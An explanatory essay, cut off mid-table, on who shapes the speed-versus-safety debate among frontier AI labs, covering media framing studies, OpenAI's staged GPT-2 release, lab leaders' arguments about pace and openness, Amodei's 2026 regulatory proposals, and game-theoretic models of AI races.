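# Who Sets the Speed-Versus-Safety Argument in Frontier AI

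## What is the speed-versus-safety argument, and who takes part in it?

The speed-versus-safety argument is a dispute over how fast companies should build more capable AI systems, and how much work on preventing harm should come first. It centres on the frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who favour speed cite economic growth, scientific progress and the danger of falling behind China. Those who favour caution warn that criminals could misuse the systems, that operators could lose control of them, and that a few firms could gain too much power. Few people at the labs want to stop altogether, so most of the dispute is over how fast to proceed and who decides.

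### Three kinds of speed

The word "speed" covers several things, and people who argue about it often switch between them without noticing. Training speed is how fast a lab's newest models gain capability. Internal speed is how soon the lab's own staff start using a new model, for instance to write code or run experiments. Release speed is how soon customers or the public can use it.

A company can slow one kind of speed without slowing the others. Suppose a lab keeps a model from the public for six months while its engineers use it every day to build the next one. Its release speed has dropped, but its training speed may have risen. Outsiders would see only the delay, because release dates are public and the rest happens inside the company. So a lab head who says "we slowed down" tells us little unless we know which speed he means. Pacing, a term that comes up often later in this history,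 means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, and a late release alone does not qualify.

### What safety costs, and who controls what

Safety investment consists of staff, computing power and testing time. Safety staff look for dangerous abilities in a model, try to break its safeguards and study why it behaves as it does. Their work needs computing power that could otherwise be used to train the next product. Testing time is the gap between the end of training and the first real use, and every week of it delays revenue. A lab can provide plenty of one of these and little of another, but a large safety team with few chips and four days to test a model still makes for a poor safety effort.

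"Control" is ambiguous too. It can mean technical control of AI systems, meaning that a system does what its operators intend and they can stop it if it doesn't. It can also mean political control over the companies, meaning that a government, a court or anyone else can make a company stop. Success at one does not bring the other; for example, a firm could have a perfectly obedient model even if nobody could overrule the firm.

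One AI professional interviewed for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) had the political worry in mind when he compared AI companies to the British firms that bought cheap Indian cotton, processed it in Britain and sold it back to India, wrecking the local textile industry. Better-behaved models would not address that worry.

Companies tend to talk about "safety", which usually refers to the systems themselves. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. In the articles from 2024, "safe" and "safety" appear 687 times, "risk" 386 times, "governance" 18 times and "ethics" 7 times. Only 16 of the 424 articles contain any form of the word "ethics". The article that uses it most announces the hiring of a compliance officer whose former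 job title at Uber included the word.

These are raw totals, so a year with more articles will show more of everything, and they combine different senses of a word. "Policy" appears 143 times in 2017, probably because in machine learning a policy is the rule by which a program picks its next action. Comparisons between words within a single year are more reliable. The audience also matters. Wilfley and colleagues found some form of "ethics" in 31 of 180 OpenAI research publications, a much higher share than on the website.

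### Framing and norms

Scholars consider this kind of word choice part of framing. In the standard account, which the political scientist Robert Entman gave in 1993, to frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them stand out, so as to suggest a particular problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy to the audience. Not every frame has all four parts, but it helps to look for them.

Two statements from late 2026 show how this works. In *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink*, the Los Angeles Times quoted Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, telling Congress that "America must win the global AI competition". For Huang, the problem is that America might lose, the cause is a foreign rival, the judgement is that national security and prosperity are at stake, and the remedy is to press on. The article also quoted Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, who had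 called for pacing that year. Amodei too thinks that the United States has to stay ahead of China, and he called a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also sees a second problem, a "most treacherous stretch of the journey", so his remedy is to slow down enough to get through it safely.

Sociologists call a struggle between rival ways of framing an issue a framing contest. Anthis and colleagues looked for such contests in about 371,000 newspaper articles, 1.4 million Twitter posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals held in 2021 and 2023. "Slow down versus speed up" was one of the three main debates they found (the others concerned how to build AI and whether it is a tool or something more like a colleague). Interviewees who engaged with the moral question tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, and seldom both. Some denied that there was any trade-off.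 One said that nobody would buy an untrustworthy model, so doing the right thing and making money were the same. Those who did see trade-offs consistently left it to somebody else to settle them. The researchers recruited interviewees through LinkedIn events and did not seek a representative sample, so the interviews show how some AI professionals talk but not how common those views are.

Anthis and colleagues also point out a risk for anyone who wants to slow AI development. People may repeat only the first half of a message such as "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation", and that half excites investors. Their example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the longest-standing advocates of slowing down, with a critical part in the decision to start the company. This is an anecdote, and Anthis and colleagues say they did not measure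 whether frames change the course of AI development.

A frame can become an industry norm, a practice that companies follow because others expect it and would object if they didn't, whether or not a law requires it. If a company drops a practice and nobody complains, it was probably a habit rather than a norm. The leading candidate for a norm today is frontier safety policies, the published rules in which labs tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

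### GPT-2: one delay, two descriptions

The best early example is GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that is tiny by today's standards. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and OpenAI trained this one on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* presented the results and announced that the company would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI released a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure.

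All four of Entman's parts are present, or nearly so. The problem was people using the model to do harm, the cause was the model's ability to produce convincing text cheaply, the judgement was that a responsible developer thinks before publishing, and the remedy was to hold the model back.

Howard (2019) wrote the next day, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, that academics who work on language had reacted mostly negatively. The complaints he listed included that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to get media hype. On this view, OpenAI was manipulating the press and should publish the model.

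The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made a more careful objection. It took no side on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up while keeping the full model, the training code and the full dataset to itself. This complaint about closed science had force because AI researchers were, as Howard noted, usually extremely open about sharing their models. The objections to OpenAI's break with that practice show that it was already a norm.

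The company had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been easier to make, that people had never depended more on social media for the truth, and that developers had to weigh misuse before releasing anything. The claim that the model was "nothing special" also looks weak. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), written by a former OpenAI intern, recalled how he had searched a dialogue model's output in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. He was shocked that GPT-2 had produced a whole story about English-speaking unicorns.

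In May OpenAI switched to what it called staged release. The February version had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size. A version about a quarter of the full size followed in May, and one with 774 million parameters in August. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, the stages left time between releases to study risks and benefits. In its August update OpenAI said that misuse of the latest version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could still change the plan. By then it was also proposing staged release as a norm for the whole field, saying it was likely to become a key foundation of responsible publication in AI.

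OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November 2019, the same day Synced published *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that motivated people could build such models without its help. Some people had already done so. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) records that several researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019, and that one of them, Connor Leahy, announced on Twitter that he meant to release his copy in open defiance.

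The nine months did not fully settle who was right. If nobody misused the model, the caution may have worked, or there may have been little danger to begin with. OpenAI's evidence by November also came mostly from the smaller versions, since the public had not yet had the largest. The announcement brought the company a great deal of press, but that doesn't establish its motive, because a sincere warning would have done the same. OpenAI had finished training the model before the argument began, and its own researchers could study it throughout, so as far as outsiders could see, staged release slowed only the release.

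### Why the companies hold so much of the floor

In February 2019, the critics were arguing about GPT-2, a model they could not run. Private information is the companies' first advantage, and it has probably grown. An independent researcher could try to rebuild GPT-2. The Los Angeles Times now puts the leading AI companies' spending on technology and data centres at hundreds of billions of dollars, so an independent researcher is not going to check a lab's claims by building a rival model.

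The money also buys expertise and publicity. In the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a British journalist said that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind". He was exaggerating, but companies had been hiring prominent academics, some of whom split their time between a university and a firm. Another journalist estimated that he got at least one email a day mentioning AI, and many university press offices can't match that effort.

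The Reuters Institute's 2018 study of six British news outlets over eight months found that nearly 60% of articles on AI were about industry products, announcements and initiatives (*UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*). Industry supplied 33% of the individual sources and academics 17%. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

News coverage of academics, too, favors those with industry ties. A follow-up study by the Reuters Institute counted mentions of the 150 most-cited AI scholars in each of Britain and the United States in 114 major news outlets up to September 2019. The 16% of scholars with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions, though they had only 18.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the scholars in each country had no mentions at all. The researchers could not tell whether industry ties led to more coverage,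 since companies may hire people who are already famous. Habit also plays a part, because reporters on a deadline go back to people who have given them good quotes before. Some reporters admitted to lifting quotes from other articles.

Those figures predate ChatGPT, which brought AI to a mass audience in late 2022. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Civil society organisations accounted for 3.5% of the people mentioned. The newspaper called industry people "AI experts" and a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, and she works for a firm that campaigns on the politics of technology, so I would trust the direction of her result more than the exact percentage.

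The habit extends beyond Britain and New York. A research team that studied Canadian newspaper coverage from 2012 to 2021 reported in The Conversation that technology journalists interviewed the same pro-AI experts over and over. One journalist defended this by saying that nobody could be better placed to talk about AI than the person making it.

When most of the speakers in press coverage come from the companies, the coverage is more likely to narrow the debate than to favor one side on speed. Huang and Amodei both count as industry voices, and they disagree. But the audience will hear a good deal about whether the labs should go faster or slower, and less about whether somebody other than the labs should decide.

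Other parties do have means of deciding, or at least of making a decision expensive. Each of them holds something that the labs need.

| Party | What it can grant or withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of labs | Information about their models, and the models themselves | They need everyone else in this table |
| Researchers and other employees | Labour, and warnings from inside | A lab can hire replacements |
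| Investors and chip suppliers | Money and computing power | They profit from growth |
| Governments and courts | Legal permission | They depend on the labs for much of what they know |
| Journalists, academics and campaign groups | Public attention and independent criticism | They seldom see inside the labs |
| Customers and voters | Revenue and approval | They are many and poorly organised |

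## What have lab leaders argued about pace, and how did their arguments change?

Lab leaders have mostly defended their pace with four arguments: that careful people should build dangerous AI before careless people do, that society adapts best if it meets AI systems early, that the builders know the dangers and should warn everyone else, and that spreading AI widely is safer than leaving it with a few companies. OpenAI has used all four at one time or another, although the last two are in tension, because anyone who believes the warnings has a reason to withhold models rather than publish them.

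### Careful people should build it

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity was almost certainly going to develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This is the simplest form of the participation argument. That December the two men founded OpenAI with a group of researchers. The email became public years later, when Musk and OpenAI went to court.

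OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders thought human-level AI could do enormous good, or enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly" (quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI is a $1 billion nonprofit dedicated to artificial intelligence research*). They wrote that when such AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest.

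The argument holds only if someone will build the technology anyway, it matters who does, and the careful group doesn't, by joining in, speed everyone else up enough to cancel the benefit of its extra care. In that case, a company may do nearly everything its competitors do, including training the most capable models it can afford, because a careful lab that falls behind has little influence over what happens.

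OpenAI made that last step explicit in its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. It wrote that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". The Charter also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

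OpenAI's promise answers a real objection. A company that wants a careful group to get there first should be willing to let another careful group win, and if it isn't, it is presumably after something else. But OpenAI alone decides who counts as value-aligned and how likely success is, and no outsider can trigger the clause. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has never named a project that qualified, though at least one competitor, founded by its own former staff, describes safety as its whole reason for existing.

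Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with a group of colleagues and founded that competitor, Anthropic, in 2021. They applied Altman's reasoning about Google to OpenAI itself, wanting someone else to develop advanced AI first. The participation argument has no obvious stopping point, since the founders of each new lab can judge the previous one careless, even if it was founded on the same argument.

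In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described a dilemma he and his Anthropic co-founders faced. Not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, but building it too fast would be reckless. Their middle way was to show that a company could "build carefully and succeed commercially". They treat commercial success as the way to make other companies more careful, because companies copy winners, and Amodei calls this a race to the top. This nearly reverses the reasoning of OpenAI's founders, who in 2015 expected freedom from financial obligations to keep them careful.

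The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that joining the field does not speed everyone up. The evidence is thin because nobody can observe the last decade without OpenAI or Anthropic, but one episode is relevant. Anthropic trained the first version of its language model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic can fairly cite the delay as restraint that may have lost it a head start. But the delay did not slow the rest of the field, and it ended less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

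### Meeting the systems early

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, using the argument for gradual release to justify holding back the larger versions. By the end of 2022, it was using much the same reasoning to justify putting systems out. It launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview", and in February 2023 Altman made the case for doing so in his essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*.

He argued that because what seems right in theory often plays out strangely in practice, developers should learn by deploying less powerful systems, so that they never have only one chance to get it right. These releases would also give people, policymakers and institutions time to see what was happening, adapt the economy and write rules. On this view, releasing a model is itself a safety measure, and a company that withholds its models deprives everyone of practice.

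Altman also argued that an early start was safer. He said many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and for its far more powerful successors to follow slowly. Part of the reason was the risk of a compute overhang, in which chips accumulate while AI software lags, so that a software breakthrough can use all of them at once and capabilities jump. Progress should be smoother if companies push ahead while chips are scarce.

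That reasoning is in tension with what OpenAI did next. In early 2025, the Trump administration publicly backed an OpenAI-led plan to invest $500 billion in AI (Pérez-Urbina, 2025, *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*). A defender could reply that chips in constant use are not a stockpile. But more computing power could let AI systems improve faster once they start doing AI research themselves, and Altman had said he wanted that stage to go slowly.

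The essay was more cautious than its reputation, though. Altman wrote that OpenAI was becoming more careful as its systems approached AGI, and that the most advanced labs might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. He listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could make OpenAI change its release plans. The essay already contained some of the call for pacing that Amodei made three and a half years later.

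The case for gradual release seems weakest in its assumption that society learns as fast as companies release products. Gradual release limits the size of each step, but small steps every few months can still outpace a legislature that needs years to pass a law. Competitors also respond with their own releases, so a series of modest steps by one company may add up to rapid change across the industry. ChatGPT itself did not reach the public gradually.

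In March 2025, OpenAI went further. *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* attributed the company's caution over GPT-2 to an outdated belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. OpenAI now expected a continuous series of improving systems, and so argued that the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, publicly objected that the release had been incremental, with lessons shared at each stage, and that none of it had depended on expecting a leap. The history of the staged release supports him on the first point, which means OpenAI was citing gradual release as a reason to be less cautious than it had been when it first practised it.

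### Warning while building

In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity. Lab heads were therefore warning about the danger before they had products to sell.

The best-known warning came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and hundreds of researchers signed it.

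Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had published an open letter calling on labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Pérez-Urbina listed 19 leading AI executives and investors and found that only Musk had signed it. He takes this as a sign that the other 18 disagreed with the worry about safety that was dominant at the time. But three of the 18, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, signed the extinction statement weeks later, so they evidently accepted that AI was dangerous but opposed a pause.

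The statement made this easy because, in Entman's terms, it gave a problem and a judgement but no cause or remedy. The organisers had kept it short so that people who disagreed about solutions could sign together, and they got a remarkable list of names. But this also meant that a lab head could sign it and train a larger model the next day without contradicting it.

Lab leaders who fear extinction usually justify building AI by saying that a single company achieves little by stopping alone, so they should keep going and ask governments to set rules that bind everyone. This relies on the participation argument. It also assumes that a person has to build AI to warn about it effectively, which is doubtful. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, resigned from Google in 2023 to speak about the long-term risks, and the press listened to him at least as closely as to any chief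 executive. A better defence of staying is that people inside the labs have information that outsiders lack, but this holds only if they share it.

Altman and Amodei then diverged in tone. In September 2024 Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now". Pérez-Urbina reads the essay as an attempt to counter gloomy visions of AI with an overwhelmingly positive one. Amodei also wrote a long essay on AI's benefits that autumn, *Machines of Loving Grace*, but he went back to warning about its risks. By June 2026 many people in the industry were saying that AI needed "better marketing". Amodei rejected the idea completely in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that people worried about AI because its risks were real, and that their concern was democratic accountability working as it should.

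### Openness

OpenAI's founders also favoured openness at first. The Next Web reported that they would encourage researchers to share their work and would share any patents with the world. In the version of the founding announcement on OpenAI's website, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted a copy of the press release on the day of the launch in which the phrase reads "as is possible safely". Whatever explains the difference, the word "safely" matters because it would let the company stop sharing whenever it judged openness to be dangerous.

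OpenAI did become less open. Wilfley and colleagues cite journalist Karen Hao's account of how co-founder Ilya Sutskever redefined openness as openness in spirit. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published, and the dispute over GPT-2 followed within a year.

From 2023, Meta was the most prominent champion of openness, releasing the weights, or parameters, of its Llama models. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take them back.

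Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, mainly warned against concentrated control of AI. He expected AI systems to mediate almost everything people read, and he thought democracy and cultural diversity would be threatened if a handful of American companies controlled those systems. He dismissed fears of extinction because he thought language models were nowhere near human-level intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, added a security argument in July 2024 in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that more people could inspect an open model for flaws, and that large institutions with more computing power could keep in check bad actors who used the same models. He acknowledged that openness also suited Meta, whose business didn't depend on selling access to models.

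A company can use this argument to justify publishing powerful models quickly and to oppose any rule that would make it keep control of them. Publishing the models also gives competitors a free base to build on, so openness probably speeds up the whole field, whatever its effect on safety.

The argument depends on defenders gaining at least as much from open models as attackers do. That was plausible for the Llama models of 2023, which could do little damage. It gets harder to believe as models improve, and it may fail first in biology, because vulnerabilities in people can't be fixed the way software flaws can. Amodei points out that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in that field.

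Zuckerberg conceded part of this in a July 2025 letter on what he called personal superintelligence. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". LeCun left later that year to start his own company. Zuckerberg still supported openness, but he now made it depend on what a given model could do, which is roughly what OpenAI had said about GPT-2. It is hard to tell how much of the change came from worry about danger and how much from the models' growing commercial value, because either would have given Meta a reason to be more selective about what it open-sourced.

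### Two studies of what the companies write

Anyone can find quotations to prove that lab leaders have become more reckless, or more responsible. Two studies tried to be more systematic.

Pérez-Urbina wanted to trace what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. He listed 19 people: the chiefs of leading AI companies and of Nvidia, partners at venture capital firms that had backed OpenAI or Anthropic, and Zuckerberg and Musk. He found 32 book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts by them that were at least 750 words long and published since 2017. He kept two texts each from the seven people who had written most on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. He excluded Hassabis and Musk because they had published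 nothing that qualified.

He then labelled the sentences. A promise that technology will bring prosperity to all counts as a point for the doctrine. Admitting a risk, or proposing a remedy that isn't mainly technical, counts against it. He weights each label one or two and adjusts the totals for text length. The adherence score is the points for minus the points against. The balance score is the smaller total divided by the sum of both, so it runs from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one. In his worked example, a text with 10 points for and 5 against has an adherence score of 5 and a balance score of one third.

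The average text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the texts ranged from extremely favourable, in Andreessen's two pieces, to extremely critical, in Amodei's 2023 remarks on his company's safety policy. Five of the seven authors were more favourable in their later text than in their earlier one. Pichai went from slightly critical in 2020 to strongly favourable in 2025. In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer acknowledged some risk, then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured more technology. The exception was Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which acknowledges no risks.

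Pérez-Urbina places these scores in a story he calls "From Safety to Action". In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries including the United States and China recognised that AI could do catastrophic harm. In May 2024, the organisers of the next summit, in Seoul, added innovation to the agenda. The February 2025 summit in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, and the American vice president, JD Vance, told attendees that he had come to discuss opportunity, not safety.

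The politics clearly changed, but the scores are much weaker evidence that the leaders' arguments changed too. Ten of the 14 texts appeared after ChatGPT, so most of the top scorers on any measure will probably be recent. Pérez-Urbina reports that four of the five texts scoring highest for quasi-religious faith in technology are recent, but five texts picked at random would usually include three or four recent ones. The five texts scoring highest for enthusiasm about quick technological fixes are all recent, which is stronger evidence, but this would still happen by chance about one time in eight.

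A high score also doesn't mean that the writer wants to go fast. Proposing a technical remedy for a danger earns two points for the doctrine, so a lab head who asks for a year's delay to build better monitoring software could earn those points for the software. Scores also depend on the occasion. One of Amodei's two texts is a speech about safety rules at a safety summit, and the other is *Machines of Loving Grace*, so they would have scored differently even if he had never changed his mind. Pérez-Urbina warns about this himself and calls his scores a guide for closer reading, not a measure of anyone's beliefs.

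The study of OpenAI by Wilfley and colleagues covers only one company but uses far more text. They grouped related words under 75 concepts and counted each concept by year, used a program to cluster short phrases by meaning, and read the documents that mentioned ethics by hand. On OpenAI's website, uses of "safe" and "safety" went from 64 in 2022 to 384 in 2023, then rose by almost another 80% in 2024. In 2019 "safety" often referred to Safety Gym, a set of OpenAI test environments for machine learning, but by 2023 and 2024 it appeared in phrases about risk, governance and committees. OpenAI also applied its labels loosely, since only seven of the 52 research articles it had tagged "Ethics & Safety" used the word "ethics" in the body.

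In the year when Altman was writing his most optimistic essays, his company was using the word "safety" on its website more than ever. The two findings are compatible because the website's technical and policy documents have different readers from an essay about the future of humanity. But anyone who says that the labs stopped talking about safety after 2023 needs to specify which documents they mean.

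Neither study shows that the writing influenced anyone. Pérez-Urbina says he cannot establish a causal link between what executives write and what happens in society. Researchers could look for one by giving different versions of an argument to different readers and comparing their opinions, or by tracing a phrase from an essay into a law or a competitor's policy. In his own explanation, influence runs at least partly the other way, because technical breakthroughs, a flood of investment and a new American government changed what the executives wrote. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI practises "ethics washing", using moral language for the sake of its reputation. Word counts alone can't establish that. It would also require comparing the words with the company's conduct, which Wilfley and colleagues leave to future research.

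### Amodei in January and June 2026

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay, on 26 January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) put its length at 20,000 words and thought it more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings. Axios, which had a copy before publication, presented it as a warning to the world in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Few academics could expect a similar reception for an essay.

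The proposed remedies on pace were modest. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that building AI is simple and takes little beyond data and computing power, so if one company holds back, others will build the same thing nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies holds back, he argued, authoritarian countries will carry on, and nobody has a way to make them stop.

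He did see room for a "slight moderation". Democracies could gain a lead of a few years by denying their rivals advanced chips and the machines that make them, then use some of that time to build more carefully. He didn't think the lead could last longer, because the rivals would learn to make their own chips. He thought industry standards and ordinary regulation could handle competition between companies within the democracies.

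In the essay, Amodei was sceptical of people who claim to prove from first principles that AI will inevitably seek power, and he complained that such clean stories often turn out wrong. Yet his own case against slowing down is a clean story about incentives, and he treated its conclusion as settled. He acknowledged that stronger evidence of danger might one day justify much stronger government action, but did not say what would make a slowdown possible.

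By June, the evidence had changed Amodei's mind about regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed laws would probably have burdened companies while missing the real dangers. Anthropic had therefore supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. After Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities, he wrote, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", he wanted binding rules like those for aircraft.

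Under Anthropic's proposal, independent testers would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would check for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release if it found the risk unacceptable, with safeguards against political favouritism. He thought stricter controls might become necessary, perhaps soon, but did not want to "get ahead of ourselves". He wanted regulators to move faster on drugs and other products that AI helps to invent.

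This was a large step from disclosure to a government veto, but the veto applies only to release. It would slow training and internal use only to the extent that companies lose interest in building models they can't sell.

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the pause people had demanded in 2023 "made little sense back then". He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argued that the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Safety researchers needed more capable models to work on, which a pause would have kept from them.

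In January he had said that a slowdown was impossible, but here he says that it would have been possible but useless. The new reason is a good one for laboratory research, since it is hard to study a behaviour that no system yet shows. But lawmakers could also have used the time. In June Amodei had compared them to Treebeard, the slow walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and warned that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in the years that Congress takes to act. A slowdown in 2023 would have given Congress some of those years, and lawmakers wouldn't have needed a more capable model to use them.

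## Does describing AI development as a race make companies race?

Lab heads who defend their pace often point to a rival close behind them. For Altman in 2015 the rival was Google, and by 2026 it was usually China. Even if such a claim is true, it can do harm, because people who believe it may hurry, which gives the rival a reason to hurry too. Game theory can show when that would happen, but not whether it has happened.

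### Winning by being careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

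A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is high, a weak team gains little by dropping its precautions.

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ from the cut. It also loses ε/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, because it would have won one time in *n* anyway and now wins with a riskier system. The teams stop cutting when the gain and loss are equal, at *s* = µ/(*en*), which here is 1.5/2, or 0.75, so the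 risk of disaster is 25%. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. Both teams would be better off if both chose complete safety, but then either could gain by cutting a little.

Now suppose each team learns its own capability but not its rival's. Its best safety level becomes half its capability, so weak teams gamble, and the overall risk doubles to 50%. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the top team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by dropping precautions and overtaking it. The formulas give these risks of disaster, with µ still at 1.5:

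| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

More teams and more enmity generally raise the risk. However, when teams know only their own capability and µ is high enough, extra teams lower it, because only weak teams take big risks and the winner of a large field is seldom weak. Surprisingly, information also raises the risk. Teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Labs that compare their models on public tests every few weeks are closer to the right-hand column.

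### When stopping pays

In that model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its seven authors work mainly at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

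Their players are two states, a leader and a follower. Each either pauses, which the model treats as perfectly safe, or races, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins. The 15% is their own estimate, based on surveys of AI researchers. Four quantities then decide what the states do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. Racing is worth an extra 0.15 on the same scale.
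- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- The cost of losing control, *C*, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so *C* = 3 means a catastrophe three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, covers doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When σ is high, the result depends more on luck and less on capability.

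With two equally capable states, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *C* = 3, the formulas give each state these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| State races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

A state that expects its rival to pause should pause, and a state that expects its rival to race should race. Both outcomes are stable, although both states prefer the first. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust, and mutual fear is what can push the states into the worse outcome. They find three other worlds: Preemption, in which both race; Safe Harmony, in which both pause; and Subversion, in which the leader pauses while the follower sprints. Which one the states are in depends on *C* and on the gap:

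| Outcome | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Mutual fear | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | does not occur |
| Leader pauses, follower sprints | does not occur | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

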